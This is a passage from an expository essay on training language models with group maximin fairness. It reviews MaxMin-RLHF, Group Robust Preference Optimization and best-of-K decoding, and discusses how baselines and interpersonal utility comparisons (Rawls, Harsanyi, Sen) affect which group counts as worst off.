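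His exception for sex, race and culture is the best support in his work for a demographic version of maximin. Suppose an AI system that screens job applicants or helps decide university admissions gives women worse chances than men. This inequality of opportunity follows sex, a characteristic Rawls names, so he would judge it from the standpoint of women as a group. But he ranks fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle, so he would want the developer to remove the disadvantage before turning to maximin. He would accept any remaining inequality only if women were better off with it.

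## Training a language model for the worst-off group

In 2024, two research teams developed methods for training language models with group maximin. Chakraborty and colleagues used reward models, as ordinary RLHF does, but fitted a separate one for each group. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues trained the language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

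### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$ and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. A group's expected reward stands in for its utility $U_g$. Training goes like this:

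1. Fit a reward model to each group's choices.
2. Let the language model answer a batch of prompts, score the responses with every reward model, and average the scores for each group.
3. Find the group with the lowest average.
4. Update the language model as ordinary RLHF would if that group's reward model were the only one.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated model.

The worst-off group can change from one update to the next. After a few updates that favour people who like short answers, people who like cheerful answers may have the lowest reward, so the next update favours them. A group that never has the lowest reward has no influence on the updates.

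Step 1 requires knowing who belongs to which group. If the data show who made each choice but not that person's group, Chakraborty and colleagues sort people by their choices. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. For each person, the algorithm multiplies together the probabilities that a reward model assigns to that person's choices, and it puts the person in the group whose model gives the highest product. If one model gives somebody's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.504. If another gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, the product is 0.072, so the person joins the first model's group. The algorithm then refits each reward model to the people in its group, and repeats the sorting and refitting until the groups stop changing. The resulting groups consist of people who make similar choices, and they need not match any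 demographic category.

### Why one reward model is not enough

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the extra reward models with a theorem about what happens without them. Let $\eta_g$ be group $g$'s share of the choices and $\epsilon$ a measure of how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is simply the distance between their choice probabilities. With more, it measures how much further $g$ is from some other group than any third group is, and the result applies when this is positive. For reward models that are linear in the features of a response, they prove that the parameters of the pooled model differ from those of the group's own model by at least

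$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_g)}{4D},$$

where $D$ is a limit on the size of the features.

In the earlier example, group A prefers a response nine times in ten and group B one time in ten, so the distance between the groups is 0.8. If A supplies 80% of the choices, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for A and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for B. These are also the distances between each group's true choice probability and the pooled figure of 0.74. The proof assumes unlimited data, so the error comes from pooling, and collecting more choices in the same proportions would not remove it.

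The theorem then relates this error to the group's loss from getting the pooled language model instead of one trained for that group alone. In the proof, this loss is at least proportional to the square of the reward error, and it grows as $\beta$ gets smaller. The published formula omits the square, which overstates the minimum loss, but the loss still rises as a group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

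These are reasons to avoid pooling, but they don't yet justify maximin, because a developer with a separate reward model for each group could just as well maximise the average reward across groups. Chakraborty and colleagues choose to maximise the minimum on ethical grounds, citing the egalitarian principle.

### The experiments

In the film-review experiment, ordinary RLHF made GPT-2 write long, positive text, while MaxMin-RLHF made it write reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that the method can find a response that suits everybody when pooled training misses it. But because a review can easily be both positive and short, the experiment doesn't test what happens when one group's gain is another's loss.

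The experiments with Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, come closer to a real conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the users, giving it a one-line description of each group's taste. They set up three pairs of groups. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that an elementary school child could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. The second pair disagreed over whether answers should be concise or very informative, and the third over whether they should be friendly and funny or unfriendly. Thirty simulated users from each group supplied the training data. After four rounds, the sorting algorithm had placed every user in the right group. This was an easy test, because all members of a group had the same instruction and the two groups' instructions were opposites.

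When the groups were unequal in size, the pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than guessing would. Chakraborty and colleagues then checked whether the trained language models also got worse for the minority. They had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers to 50 test prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's taste. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. In each pair of tastes, the one on the right is the minority's when the groups are unequal.

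| | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

When the groups go from equal in size to a ten-to-one split, the minority's win rate falls by seven or eight points in every pair, and the trained model serves the minority worse than the original model did. The majority's win rate hardly changes. MaxMin-RLHF keeps both groups' win rates above 54% throughout.

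Comparing MaxMin-RLHF with the bottom row overstates its advantage. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users behind the MaxMin models as evenly split, so the fair comparison is with the middle row. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over that row for whichever group does worse is 5.5 points in the first pair, 0.8 in the second and 2.9 in the third. With only 50 prompts, chance can easily move a win rate by seven points. All three differences favour MaxMin-RLHF, which is some evidence for it, but the evidence that unequal data hurts minorities is stronger than the evidence that maximin is the best remedy. A developer with ten-to-one data could instead give each group's choices the same total weight in a single reward model, which should bring the results close to the middle row.

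The win rates also reflect more than the tastes they are meant to measure. If "friendly" and "unfriendly" were exact opposites, every win for one group would be a loss for the other, and the two percentages would add up to 100. Under MaxMin-RLHF they add up to 113, so GPT-4 must sometimes have judged the trained model's answer better for both groups, perhaps because it was a better answer overall.

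Chakraborty and colleagues cite differences in preference between races, age groups and genders as motivation for their work, but their experiments include no demographic groups. The members of a demographic group, such as women or men, Hindus or Muslims, don't all follow a single instruction, so an algorithm that sorts people by their choices would have a much harder time identifying these groups.

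### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh and colleagues start from direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that needs no separate reward model. It relies on a fact about the drift penalty. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Let $\rho(x,y)$ be the probability that a policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, divided by the starting model's probability of doing so. Solving for $r$ then gives the reward that the policy implies:

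$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(x,y) + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}.$$

The prompt term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. A developer can therefore put the implied reward straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model itself until it predicts people's choices well. If somebody preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, the loss on that choice is

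$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho(x,y_l)\big).$$

Direct preference optimisation minimises the average of this loss over all the data. Ramesh and colleagues average it within each group to get a group loss $L_g(\pi)$, then minimise the largest group loss.

This method gives each group a weight and changes the weights gradually, whereas MaxMin-RLHF switches abruptly from one group to another. At each step, the algorithm draws one person's choice from the data, computes the loss on it, and multiplies the weight of that person's group by exp(step size × loss), where the step size is small. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the language model, by more if the group has a larger weight. Both the weight update and the model update correct for group size, so that a group doesn't have less influence merely because the algorithm draws its choices less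 often.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, and the step size is 0.5. After one step, on average, the weights are 55% and 45%. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would be 88% and 12%. In practice the extra weight lowers the worse group's loss, and the weights level off.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches the best possible worst-group loss, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. The proof covers models in which training updates only the final layer, but their language-model experiment updates every layer.

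A group's loss can differ from how badly the model serves it. Suppose one group's members are evenly split between two responses, while another group's members all prefer the same one. No model can predict the divided group's choices better than a coin toss, so its loss can't go below $\log 2$, about 0.69. Any move towards the response the united group prefers raises the divided group's loss above that. If both groups use the same prompts and the model can't tell them apart, minimising the larger loss means leaving the model unchanged. Yet the move would please everyone in the united group and as many members of the divided group as it annoyed.

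### The test on five countries

Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method has been tested on real people's opinions. Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology, and records how many people in each country chose each answer. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on the data for Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each question, they treated the country's most common answer as the preferred response and a randomly chosen other answer as the rejected one. They used a variant of direct preference optimisation with a squared loss, which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of pushing them ever further apart.

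Over five runs, the reweighted version had a lower loss for the worst-served country than the ordinary version, ordered more of that country's answer pairs correctly, and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. The paper presents these results in charts, without exact figures. In both versions, the lowest accuracy for any country is between 65% and 80%. The worst country's loss is between 1,400 and 2,200, on a scale where a model that had learned nothing would score 2,500. Each country's test set holds only a tenth of the questions, about 31 for China and 71 for Japan.

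The algorithm gave extra weight to groups 2 and 5, on which the model had performed worst before this stage of training. If the numbers follow the order the paper lists the countries in, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has more data than any other country in the test, so groups with little data are not the only ones the model can serve badly.

Ramesh and colleagues used only the most common answer in each country to represent the whole country, which limits what the result means for group maximin. If 45% of Nigerians choose one answer and 40% another, the training data include only the first.

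The prompts also begin with "Opinion of people in" and the country's name, so the model can learn one answer for Egypt and another for Japan. Ramesh and colleagues prove that when the prompt identifies the group like this, applying maximin to the rewards changes nothing, because an ideal model would give each group its own best response, which is also what ordinary RLHF aims for. They therefore apply maximin to the prediction loss instead. In their experiment, a small model's training effort and limited capacity must be divided among the countries. The experiment doesn't test the harder problem of training a chatbot that must answer everyone in the same style.

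Ramesh and colleagues also ran simulations with two artificial groups, 300 choices and 20 repetitions. When the groups differed only in size, with an 80/20 split, weighting each choice by the inverse of its group's size did nearly as well as the new method. The new method had a clear advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In a few set-ups the squared-loss version overfitted, and its worst-group error was larger than with ordinary training. In the published version, they state that the method offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that it often improves results for the worst group but worsens the average. For developers who find that trade-off unacceptable, they offer a softer objective that combines the average loss with the worst group's loss.

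### Maximin as a weighted average

The maximin policy, which maximises the lowest group utility, also always maximises some weighted average of group utilities. This helps explain what the training methods do.

Give each group a weight $w_g$ of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. For a given policy, the smallest weighted average we can form is the one that puts all the weight on the worst-off group. The lowest group utility is therefore

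$$\min_g U_g(\pi) = \min_{w} \sum_g w_g\, U_g(\pi),$$

and maximin becomes a game. The developer picks a policy to make the sum large, and an opponent picks weights to make it small. The sum is linear in the weights. It is also linear in the policy, because a half-and-half mixture of two policies gives every group the average of what it would get under each. In games like this, by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, it makes no difference who moves first:

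$$\max_\pi \min_w \sum_g w_g\, U_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_w \max_\pi \sum_g w_g\, U_g(\pi) \;=\; v.$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the maximin policy and $w^*$ the weights that an opponent who moved first would choose. Then

$$v = \max_\pi \sum_g w^*_g\, U_g(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_g w^*_g\, U_g(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \min_g U_g(\pi^*) = v.$$

The chain starts and ends with $v$, so both inequalities must be equalities. The left-hand equality means that $\pi^*$ maximises the average with weights $w^*$. The right-hand equality means that the weighted average of the groups' utilities equals the lowest of them, so every group with positive weight must have that lowest utility.

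In the example of the ten chatbot users, the policy Plain gives the under-60s an average of 7 and the over-60s an average of 5.5, and mixing in some of Brisk would lower the over-60s' average. Maximin therefore puts all the weight on the over-60s and selects the policy that is best for them.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, use the same argument with the drift penalty included. The penalty doesn't depend on the group, so the argument still works, and for any given weights the best policy is

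$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_g w_g\, r_g(x,y)\Big).$$

Ordinary RLHF would produce the same policy as MaxMin-RLHF if it used the right weighted average of the groups' reward models as its reward model, so MaxMin-RLHF is in effect a search for those weights.

Maximin still differs from the average rule because its weights depend on which policies are available. The average rule weights groups by their share of the population, so a developer can write the weights down before seeing any policies. Under maximin, if somebody invents a style of answer that suits older users much better, the weight may move to another group, although nobody's moral importance has changed.

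### When the best policy is a coin toss

When groups have opposed preferences, the maximin policy may have to randomise. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a friendly one that group F likes and a curt one that group C likes.

| | Friendly response | Curt response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group F | 10 | 0 |
| Group C | 2 | 8 |

If the model always gives the friendly response, the lower utility is 2. If it always gives the curt one, the lower utility is 0. Now let it give the friendly response with probability $p$. The expected utilities are

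$$U_F = 10p, \qquad U_C = 2p + 8(1-p) = 8 - 6p.$$

As $p$ rises, group F gains and group C loses, so the minimum is highest at $p = \tfrac12$, where both groups get 5. A model that chooses between the two answers with equal probability therefore does better by group maximin than any model that always gives the same answer.

The weights here are 3/8 for group F and 5/8 for group C, so the friendly response is worth 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 2 = 5 and the curt one is worth 5/8 × 8 = 5. The same weights appear in the MaxMin-RLHF training loop if we leave out the drift penalty. An update for group F pushes $p$ up in proportion to 10, and an update for group C pushes it down in proportion to 6. For $p$ to hover around one half, three in every eight updates must be for group F.

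But knowing the weights wouldn't be enough to find the policy. Under these weights every policy scores 5, whatever its value of $p$, including the one that is always friendly and leaves group C with 2. A developer who trained on the weighted average could end up with any of them. Son and colleagues show that the drift penalty solves this problem, because it gives each set of weights only one best policy.

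The groups are equal only in expectation. In any single conversation, one group's members get the answer they like and the other group's members don't. With many prompts, the model can reach the same equality without randomness, for instance by being friendly about cooking and curt about taxes. Group F then does badly on every tax question, but its average doesn't show this. Good and bad answers may even out for someone who uses a chatbot every day, but they can't for someone who asks one important question.

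The coin toss is needed only because the model responds to everyone in the same way. If its input showed which style each person preferred, it could give each person the answer they liked, and the groups would get 10 and 8.

### Picking the best of several answers

A different version of maximin works on one answer at a time and requires no further training of the language model. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* (Yoon, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) modifies a common technique in which a language model generates $K$ responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the best. In the modified version, several reward models score every response, and the user receives the response whose lowest score is highest.

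This can give a different result from maximin training. If the example also includes a polite but brief response worth 4 to each group, the lowest scores are 2 for the friendly response, 0 for the curt one and 4 for the polite one, so the best-of-$K$ method picks the polite one. Maximin training on expected rewards would never use it, because a coin toss between the other two gives each group 5 on average. With the method of Yoon and colleagues, each group's expected utility is 4 instead of 5, but neither group ever gets less than 4.

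The method also lets a developer change the list of groups quickly by adding or removing a reward model. But generating each answer takes $K$ times as much computation, and every reward model must score all $K$ candidates. The method also can't reliably return a kind of answer that the language model rarely writes. If only one response in a hundred is curt, a batch of eight will usually contain none.

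In the paper, the reward models represent criteria such as harmlessness, helpfulness and conciseness, not groups of people. Different users give these criteria different weights, which a developer often doesn't know. But if a response's value to each user is a weighted average of its scores, it can't be less than the lowest score. For example, a response that scores at least 4 on every criterion is worth at least 4 to every such user.

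Son and colleagues refine this by building an answer block by block. The language model proposes several versions of the next block of text, and separate models predict how well the finished answer would score on each objective. The algorithm starts with equal weights, shifts them towards the objectives that are doing worst, and keeps the block with the best weighted score before moving on. In tests with up to ten objectives, they found higher worst-case rewards than with the methods they compared it to. *DARC*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, describes a less strict method that chooses among finished responses and limits disagreement between raters instead of considering only the lowest score.

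### Where the methods stand

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) calls MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences, but its main finding is that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the worst-off group supplies little of the data. Other researchers have criticised MaxMin-RLHF for considering only one group at a time. *APPA* (2026) points out that training only on the worst-off group's reward ignores the other groups' rewards, and that learning may stall once the worst-off group improves. APPA instead gives every group some weight and increases the weight of groups the model has served badly. *TriAlign* (2026) adds the product of the groups' rewards to its objective, which also favours groups that are far behind without ignoring the rest.

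*TPO* (2026) notes that both of the 2024 methods are also limited by treating each group's data as fixed. They protect against uncertainty about which group matters most, but not against a group's members asking new kinds of questions or changing their minds after the developer collects the data.

Group maximin is one of several ideas for dealing with disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and sorts the field by three aims: covering the range of views people hold, answering faithfully from a requested perspective, and matching how often people in a population give each answer. None of these aims is to raise the worst-off group's utility.

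The experiments are still far from commercial chatbots. They use GPT-2, Tulu2-7B and Gemma-2B, which are small by current standards, and most of the groups are artificial. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), a recent study of how averaging hurts minority groups, also uses controlled data and leaves preference data from real products to future work. Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Ramesh and colleagues report using their methods in a deployed model, and it is unclear whether any AI company trains its products with group maximin.

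## Measuring how well off a group is

Every update in MaxMin-RLHF begins by finding the group with the lowest average reward. This requires comparing rewards between groups, but the data that developers usually collect doesn't support that comparison. People are asked which of two responses they prefer, but not whether they are better or worse off than someone else.

### The constant that choices leave open

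Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry reward changes none of the predicted choices, so the right constant can't be determined from the data. With a single reward model, the choice of constant is harmless. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, subtracts the reward of one fixed response from all the others to simplify a proof, because the two versions are equivalent. The choice is also harmless if a developer maximises the average of several groups' rewards, since adding a constant to one group's rewards raises the average equally under every policy. Under group maximin, however, adding that constant can mean the group no longer counts as the worst off.

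Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. Group 1 values the first at 1 and the second at 0, while group 2 values the first at 0 and the second at 0.5. The formula predicts that group 1 chooses the first response 73% of the time and that group 2 chooses the second 62% of the time. If the model gives the first response with probability $p$, and we leave out the drift penalty, the groups' utilities are

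$$U_1 = p, \qquad U_2 = 0.5(1-p).$$

Group 1 gains and group 2 loses as $p$ rises, so the lower of their two utilities is highest where the utilities are equal. Solving $p = 0.5(1-p)$ gives $p = \tfrac13$.

Adding 0.5 to both of group 2's values makes them 0.5 and 1. Their difference is still 0.5, so the predicted choices stay the same. But group 2's utility is now $0.5p + (1-p) = 1 - 0.5p$, which equals group 1's at $p = \tfrac23$. The model gives the first response twice as often as before, although nobody's preferences have changed.

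The constant also changes which group seems worst off under a given policy. If the model gives each of the two responses half the time, group 1 averages 0.5. Group 2 averages 0.25 with the original values, so it is the worst-off group. With the new values it averages 0.75, so group 1 is worst off instead.

### Levels, regret and gains

Since choices don't determine the constant, a developer has to pick a baseline for measuring each group's utility. The table shows the same example with several baselines. Each row gives the two groups' scores and the value of $p$ that makes them equal, which is also the maximin choice.

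| What the developer measures | Group 1 | Group 2 | $p$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw level | $p$ | $0.5(1-p)$ | 1/3 |
| Level, with 0.5 added to group 2 | $p$ | $1-0.5p$ | 2/3 |
| Regret (lower is better) | $1-p$ | $0.5p$ | 2/3 |
| Gain over a 50/50 starting model | $p-0.5$ | $0.25-0.5p$ | 1/2 |
| Share of the range from worst to best | $p$ | $1-p$ | 1/2 |

Using the raw levels means assuming that zero is the same level of wellbeing in both groups. Each group is at zero when it gets the response it likes less, so the groups are assumed to be equally badly off at their worst. Group 1 gains more from getting its favourite response because its preference is stronger, and the rule compensates by giving group 2 its favourite two-thirds of the time.

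Regret is the gap between what a group gets and the most it could get under any policy. Adding a constant to a group's rewards changes both figures equally, so regret stays the same. But comparing regrets across groups makes the moral assumption that a group with its favourite policy has no complaint, however badly off it is. In the example, using regret gives the same answer as adding 0.5 to group 2's values, because both methods treat the groups as equally well off when each has its favourite policy. Group 1 loses more when it doesn't get its favourite, so it gets it two-thirds of the time.

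Measuring gains over the starting model assumes that the starting model treats the groups fairly. In the example, any move away from 50/50 hurts one of the groups, so the developer makes no change. If the starting model had given the first response 90% of the time, the developer would have kept it at 90% for the same reason. A group's disadvantage under the starting model therefore doesn't count when measuring how well off the group is.

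The last row rescales each group's utility to run from 0 under its worst policy to 1 under its best. This assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally to every group, so a group that cares a lot about a prompt counts the same as one that hardly cares.

In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) connect these choices to bargaining theory, the study of how parties with conflicting interests might compromise. They study prediction models rather than chatbots, and show that existing methods for protecting the worst-off group correspond to different classical bargaining solutions. They favour relative improvement, which is a group's improvement over a simple baseline as a fraction of the most it could have improved.

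The main example is a model that predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age, using 2018 census survey data. The baseline ignores age and predicts the average income for everybody. The possible improvement over this baseline is roughly ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the larger regret gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers minus 74%, so predictions for white workers are worse than the baseline's. Maximising the smaller relative improvement gives each group 57% of its possible improvement.

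Rough arithmetic shows why. If the possible improvement is 10 units for non-white workers and 1 unit for white workers, the first model leaves non-white workers 1.8 units short of their best and white workers 1.74 units short. Their regrets are therefore about equal, as the rule is designed to make them. The second model is 2.5 units worse for non-white workers and 1.3 units better for white workers. Han and colleagues regard the first model's result as a failure, and prove that their own criterion never leaves a group worse off than the baseline. But someone who thinks a unit of error matters equally in both groups could reasonably prefer the first model.

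### Disagreement mistaken for deprivation

Even with a fixed baseline, a group's reward can be low because its members disagree with each other. Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's preference for a response as the share of members who prefer it. If 90% of a group prefer one response to another, the gap between their rewards under the Bradley-Terry formula is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9$, or about 2.20. If the split is 60/40, the gap is only $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

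Suppose each group gets the response that most of its members prefer, and we set the reward of the less popular response to zero. The united group then scores 2.20 and the divided group 0.41. A maximin algorithm would concentrate on the divided group, even though switching to the other response would please fewer of its members.

The divided group is worse off in one sense, since 40% of its members got the response they like less, compared with 10% in the united group. But this happens because its members want different things and the model gives them all the same response. It doesn't show that the model favours other groups.

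The reward also doesn't show whether members disagree. A gap of about 0.4 could come from a group in which everybody slightly prefers the same response and chooses it 60% of the time, or from one in which 60% of members gain 5 units from the response and 40% lose 5. The second group's average gain is 1 unit, but the fitted gap is the same because choices only weakly reflect how much people care. The response makes 40% of the second group much worse off, while the first group loses little whichever response is chosen.

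If two groups want opposite responses to the same prompt, the choice of baseline makes a large difference. Let group 1's reward gap be $a$ and group 2's be $b$. If reward is measured from each group's less popular response, maximin gives group 1's favourite with probability $b/(a+b)$, while minimising the larger regret gives it with probability $a/(a+b)$. With gaps of 2.20 and 0.41, these probabilities are 16% and 84%. If the groups are equal in size, the 16% policy gives only about 40% of people the response they prefer, while always giving the favourite of group 1, the more united group, would do so for 65%.

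Ramesh and colleagues avoid the free constant by comparing prediction losses, which depend only on differences between rewards. But disagreement within a group also raises its loss. Even if the model predicts each group's split exactly, the average loss is about 0.67 for the 60/40 group and 0.33 for the 90/10 group, so the algorithm would still give more weight to the more divided group.

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, explain the problem for models trained with squared loss. Their formula splits a group's loss into two parts:

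$$\text{loss} = \text{(distance from the best possible prediction)}^2 + \text{noise}.$$

Better training can reduce the error but not the noise. Suppose one group has an error of 0.01 and noise of 0.30, while another has an error of 0.10 and noise of 0.05. Their losses are 0.31 and 0.15, so minimising the larger loss targets the first group, for which the model is already nearly perfect. Noise keeps that group's loss at 0.30 or above, so the objective gives no reason to reduce the second group's loss below 0.15, even though its avoidable error is ten times as large.

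Hastings and colleagues credit an earlier remedy to Agarwal and Zhang. It subtracts from each group's loss the lowest loss that any available model could achieve for that group, then minimises the largest remainder. This is regret again, with losses in place of utilities. In the example, if the best model for each group makes no avoidable error, the remainders are 0.01 and 0.10, so training now targets the second group. This remedy requires extra computation because the developer must first train a separate model for every group. Hastings and colleagues give a method that reaches the same goal with less computation. The developer still needs enough data from each group to separate noise from error, which is difficult for small groups.

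### Can anyone compare utilities between people?

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no scientific test can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. His example was a story about a high-caste Brahmin who rejected the utilitarian view by saying he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he thought no observation could refute the claim. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as everybody recognised this as an ethical assumption, not a finding of economics.

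Harsanyi was more optimistic. In a 1955 paper, he argued that people make these comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. He thought such judgements could be mistaken but were not arbitrary, because people are basically similar, and upbringing and biology can explain much of how they differ.

The same paper contains a theorem that AI researchers often cite in support of adding up people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes this before criticising the approach. The theorem assumes that each person's choices between risky prospects, and society's, are consistent enough to represent with a utility function. If society also prefers whatever everybody prefers, its utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Aouad and colleagues state a version that also requires society to treat people symmetrically,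 which makes the weights equal.

The theorem doesn't provide the comparisons, however. If we double the numbers that represent one person's utility and halve that person's weight, the weighted sum stays the same. Treating people symmetrically therefore has a definite meaning only once their utilities are on a common scale.

Around 1970, Amartya Sen argued that people's well-being can be partly comparable, a middle position between measuring everybody precisely and refusing to compare at all. For example, we can judge that Nero's enjoyment as Rome burned was smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans without knowing exactly how much anybody gained or lost.

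Sen's approach suggests that a developer could test how much the maximin policy varies across the reward constants they consider reasonable. In the earlier example, adding a constant $c$ between 0 and 0.5 to group 2's rewards makes the maximin policy $p = (0.5 + c)/1.5$. A developer who can only narrow $c$ to between 0 and 0.1 can still conclude that $p$ should be between 0.33 and 0.4. If any $c$ from 0 to 0.5 seems reasonable, $p$ could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67, and the choice data will not narrow that range.

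Sen and other theorists also worked out which comparisons different rules require. The average rule requires comparing gains and losses, such as whether a change helps one person more than it hurts another. Individual maximin requires comparing levels, to tell who is worst off, but not the sizes of gains and losses. Group maximin combines the two rules and requires more data than either, because it averages gains and losses within each group and then compares the groups' average levels.

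### Primary goods instead of satisfaction

Rawls avoided most of these difficulties by comparing people's primary goods instead of their satisfaction. Primary goods are things citizens need whatever their aims in life, and other people can observe most of them without knowing how satisfied anyone is.

Rawls also thought satisfaction was the wrong thing to compare. In a 1982 essay, he imagines one person who is content with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If society equalised satisfaction, the second person would get more money. Rawls objects that adults are partly responsible for their tastes and can adjust them to what they can fairly expect.

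A chatbot developer could measure which group gets the most factual errors, has the most reasonable requests refused, or gets the worst answers in its own language, instead of asking which group likes the chatbot's answers least. Suppose older users ask about their medicines and get warm, confident answers that are often wrong. A reward model fitted to their choices may score these answers highly, because the users can't see the errors that a pharmacist would find by checking the answers.

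This approach also works when members of a group disagree with each other, since a group split 60/40 over tone can still get accurate answers every time. But it is little help in measuring how well a group is served on tone itself, or on political and religious questions that have no agreed standard for a good answer. Much of the disagreement that motivates group maximin is about these matters.

A developer who uses several goods must also decide how to weigh them. If one group gets more factual errors and another gets more refusals, the developer needs a common index to say which is worse off. Rawls hoped to limit this problem by working out weights only for the least advantaged. That works if one group has less of everything, but otherwise we need the weights to identify the least advantaged group.

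Sen accepted part of Rawls's case against measuring satisfaction. People who have lived with hardship may lower their expectations, so a survey of how content they are can miss what they lack. Users who have never had a good chatbot in their own language might likewise rate a mediocre one highly. But Sen objected to primary goods too, because people differ in what they can do with them. A wheelchair user may need more income than somebody else to get around equally well, and an accurate page of text is less useful to a person who reads with difficulty. He proposed comparing people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. For a chatbot, this would mean checking whether users managed to fill in the form or understand the diagnosis, which costs much more than collecting their choices between responses.

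### How alignment researchers handle the problem

Researchers who combine several people's rewards have measured them in different ways. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies the Nash rule, which maximises the product of the parties' utilities. The original version measures each party's reward relative to the response that party likes least, and mentions a reference policy as an alternative baseline. A 2026 revision instead adds the same positive constant to everyone's rewards, and notes that different constants may lead to different policies.

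Whether adding a constant to the groups' values changes the policy depends on the rule. In the example with two responses, the Nash rule with no added constant gives each response half the time. If we add 1 to every value in both groups, the Nash rule always gives the first response. Group maximin stays at one-third, because a shared constant raises both groups equally. Only a constant that differs between groups can change the maximin policy, and fitting a separate reward model to each group does not determine those constants.

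Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, show experimentally how much the scale of agents' rewards can matter. They simulated five warehouses and an inspector who can monitor only one at a time. In one version, five agents each care about a different warehouse, and the researchers multiplied each agent's penalties for incidents by a random number. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same. The index was 0.29 when they maximised the lowest raw reward, and 0.02 when they used a rule based only on each agent's ranking of the possible policies.

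This comparison somewhat favours the ranking rule because Alamdari and colleagues rescaled each agent's results to run from 0 to 1 before computing the index. If an agent with large penalties really did suffer more from an incident, protecting that agent would be a reason to use maximin. But we can't tell from behaviour alone whether larger penalties reflect greater suffering.

There is also more than one way to rescale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder by a list of weights on the features of an outcome, and scales every list to the same geometric length before averaging. It mentions scaling the weights to add up to 1 as an alternative. Suppose one person cares about a single feature and another cares equally about two. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, both people have the same total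 weight. If the lists are scaled to a length of 1, the first person's weights are 1 and 0 and the second's are 0.71 and 0.71, so the second has 41% more total weight.

In other settings the choice seems to matter less. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a language model to balance objectives such as helpfulness and humour according to weights in the prompt. During training, an algorithm searched for the weightings on which the model did worst. To stop objectives with large reward values from dominating this search, they replaced each reward with a smoothed version of its rank within a batch. Rescaling the rewards to a fixed range instead made little difference to the trade-offs the model achieved. But both methods put the objectives on a common scale, and the language model still trained on the original rewards. So the result doesn't show that a developer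 can safely skip the adjustment, or that the choice would matter as little when comparing demographic groups.

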